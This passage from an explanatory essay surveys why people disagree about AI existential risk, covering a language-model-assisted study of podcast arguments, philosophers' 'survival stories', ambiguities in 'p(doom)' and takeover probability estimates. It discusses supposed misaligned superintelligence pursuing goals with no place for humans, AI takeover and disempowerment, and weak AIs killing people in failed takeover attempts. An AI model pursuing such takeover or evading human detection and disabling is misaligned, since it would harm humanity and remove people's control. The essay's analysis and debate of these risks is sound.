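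The participants exchanged arguments and information, but neither group changed its views much. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a passage quoted by Ethical Psychology, concluded that the disagreement can't be due to a lack of information or of contact with the other side, because the project supplied plenty of both. Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of his article, says that the groups differed mainly about the long-term future and about who has the burden of proof. One person might want strong evidence before believing that anything will destroy a civilisation as resilient as ours, while another might want it before believing that it is safe to build something more intelligent than we are, so both could read the same experiment and keep their views.

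In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied why people disagree about existential risk from AI, using statements about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They had language models break each argument into premises, which could be facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims or values. They then paired optimists' arguments about existential risk with pessimists' and had the models look for the claims at the root of each disagreement.

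| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly disagree about how AI works and what it will do. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both think human extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AIs defending people against bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

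Both pessimists and optimists argued from assumptions about AI's motives, but pessimists did so more often. The pessimists' leading argument, which 12 speakers made in 14 chains of reasoning, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Only six of the optimists' chains relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is a product of human design, not evolution. Ten relied on the claim that there is no credible way to build a superintelligence soon. Rapid progress in AI might change the forecasts of optimists in this second group without changing their views about AI's motives.

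Podcast guests aren't a sample of experts, and they don't always state their values, so the models had to infer more than two-fifths of the value premises from the rest of what a speaker said. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains they checked, but they were checking how well the models extracted arguments, not how well the models classified the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues point out that the forecasting institute's project also traced the dispute to causes and forecasts, which makes the finding more believable.

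### An exchange about survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four "survival stories", all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy humanity. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happened, AI might have goals that gave it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that did have a reason.

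If each of the four stories had a 90 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Lowering the chance of failure to 50 per cent for the story about goals would reduce the risk to about 36 per cent, so someone optimistic only about motive could still be quite worried.

Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the three philosophers haven't given good reasons to doubt the story about goals. The philosophers expect AIs to work for some people against others, and so to come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states do this too, yet we don't usually conclude that a powerful state would destroy humanity unless someone describes how, for example with nuclear weapons and a leader willing to use them. He makes much the same point about instrumental convergence that Thorstad made with his example of robbing banks.

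He also questions their evidence that training goes wrong. One of their examples is a model that learned to ask a question before solving any equation, even when it already had all the information it needed. The researchers who reported it deliberately designed many of their examples to go wrong, and said the examples reveal little about how often training goes wrong in practice.

Svarc is right that an annoying habit is a long way from destroying humanity. His comparison with states is less reassuring, because both sides in this exchange count permanent loss of autonomy as destruction. Powerful states have seldom exterminated the people they conquered, but they have very often ruled them. Colonies could hope to win independence, partly because their rulers had rivals and were no cleverer than the colonized. Under that broad definition, an AI could "destroy humanity" while everybody lived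 in comfort, so a forecast based on survival stories isn't an estimate of how likely we are to die.

### What people mean by "doom"

The slang term "p(doom)", meaning the probability of a disaster from AI, is ambiguous in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog puts it at 2.6 per cent and defines it as misaligned AI killing *or* disempowering everyone. A commenter on Soares's post had assumed that nearly everyone there expected extinction, and asked whether the term meant unaligned AI, everybody dying, or bad outcomes in general.

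Christiano's estimates vary widely with the outcome he is forecasting. He gives an 11 per cent chance that most people die because of a takeover and a 20 per cent chance that most die from any cause within ten years of powerful AI. He puts takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future at 46 per cent. A journalist could fairly call any of these his estimate of doom. In a podcast interview he gave a "10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" with many or most people dead, which Al-Sibai reported under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, using only the top of that range.

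The ambiguity can also hide a disagreement about values. A comment on *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* suggests that the people who first worked on these risks cared unusually strongly about the distant future, whereas many who joined later, and the general public, care more about the next few decades. The first group would see a future in which humans live comfortably but lose control of the galaxies as doom, while many in the second group might find it acceptable.

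### Should the number change what we do?

Greenblatt doubts that the death rate in an AI takeover matters much for policy. He thinks someone who expects 25 per cent of people to die should act much like someone who expects 90 per cent to die. Christiano agrees, because he already finds a 10 per cent chance of billions of deaths unacceptable and also cares about what sort of civilisation people build.

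Christiano thinks there is about a 15 per cent chance that AI built by people takes over, given the efforts he expects to prevent it. He thinks the chance would be closer to 50 per cent if nobody tried, though he finds it hard to say what making no effort would mean. On these rough figures, those efforts reduce the risk by 35 percentage points. With 8.1 billion people alive, that saves about 700 million lives on average if a takeover would kill a quarter of them, and about 2.7 billion if it would kill 95 per cent. It is hard to think of a safety measure that would be worth taking to save 2.7 billion lives but not to save 700 million.

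Disagreement about the chance of a takeover has more effect. If that chance were 0.1 per cent and half of people would die, removing the risk completely would save about 4 million lives on average, but a government might save more by spending the same money on malaria. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban because they see almost no chance of surviving without one. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who suggests that the risk from takeover is between 1 and 40 per cent, would rather try many measures at once.

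The difference between death and lost control also matters when a policy affects only one of them. A treaty that left AI in charge but guaranteed everyone's safety would prevent deaths but not the loss of control. Greenblatt says some measures could save lives even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run, because weak AIs might kill many people in failed attempts, perhaps by releasing a disease. Stocks of vaccines and protective equipment might help against such an attack, but they would be useless against an AI whose factories were boiling the oceans.
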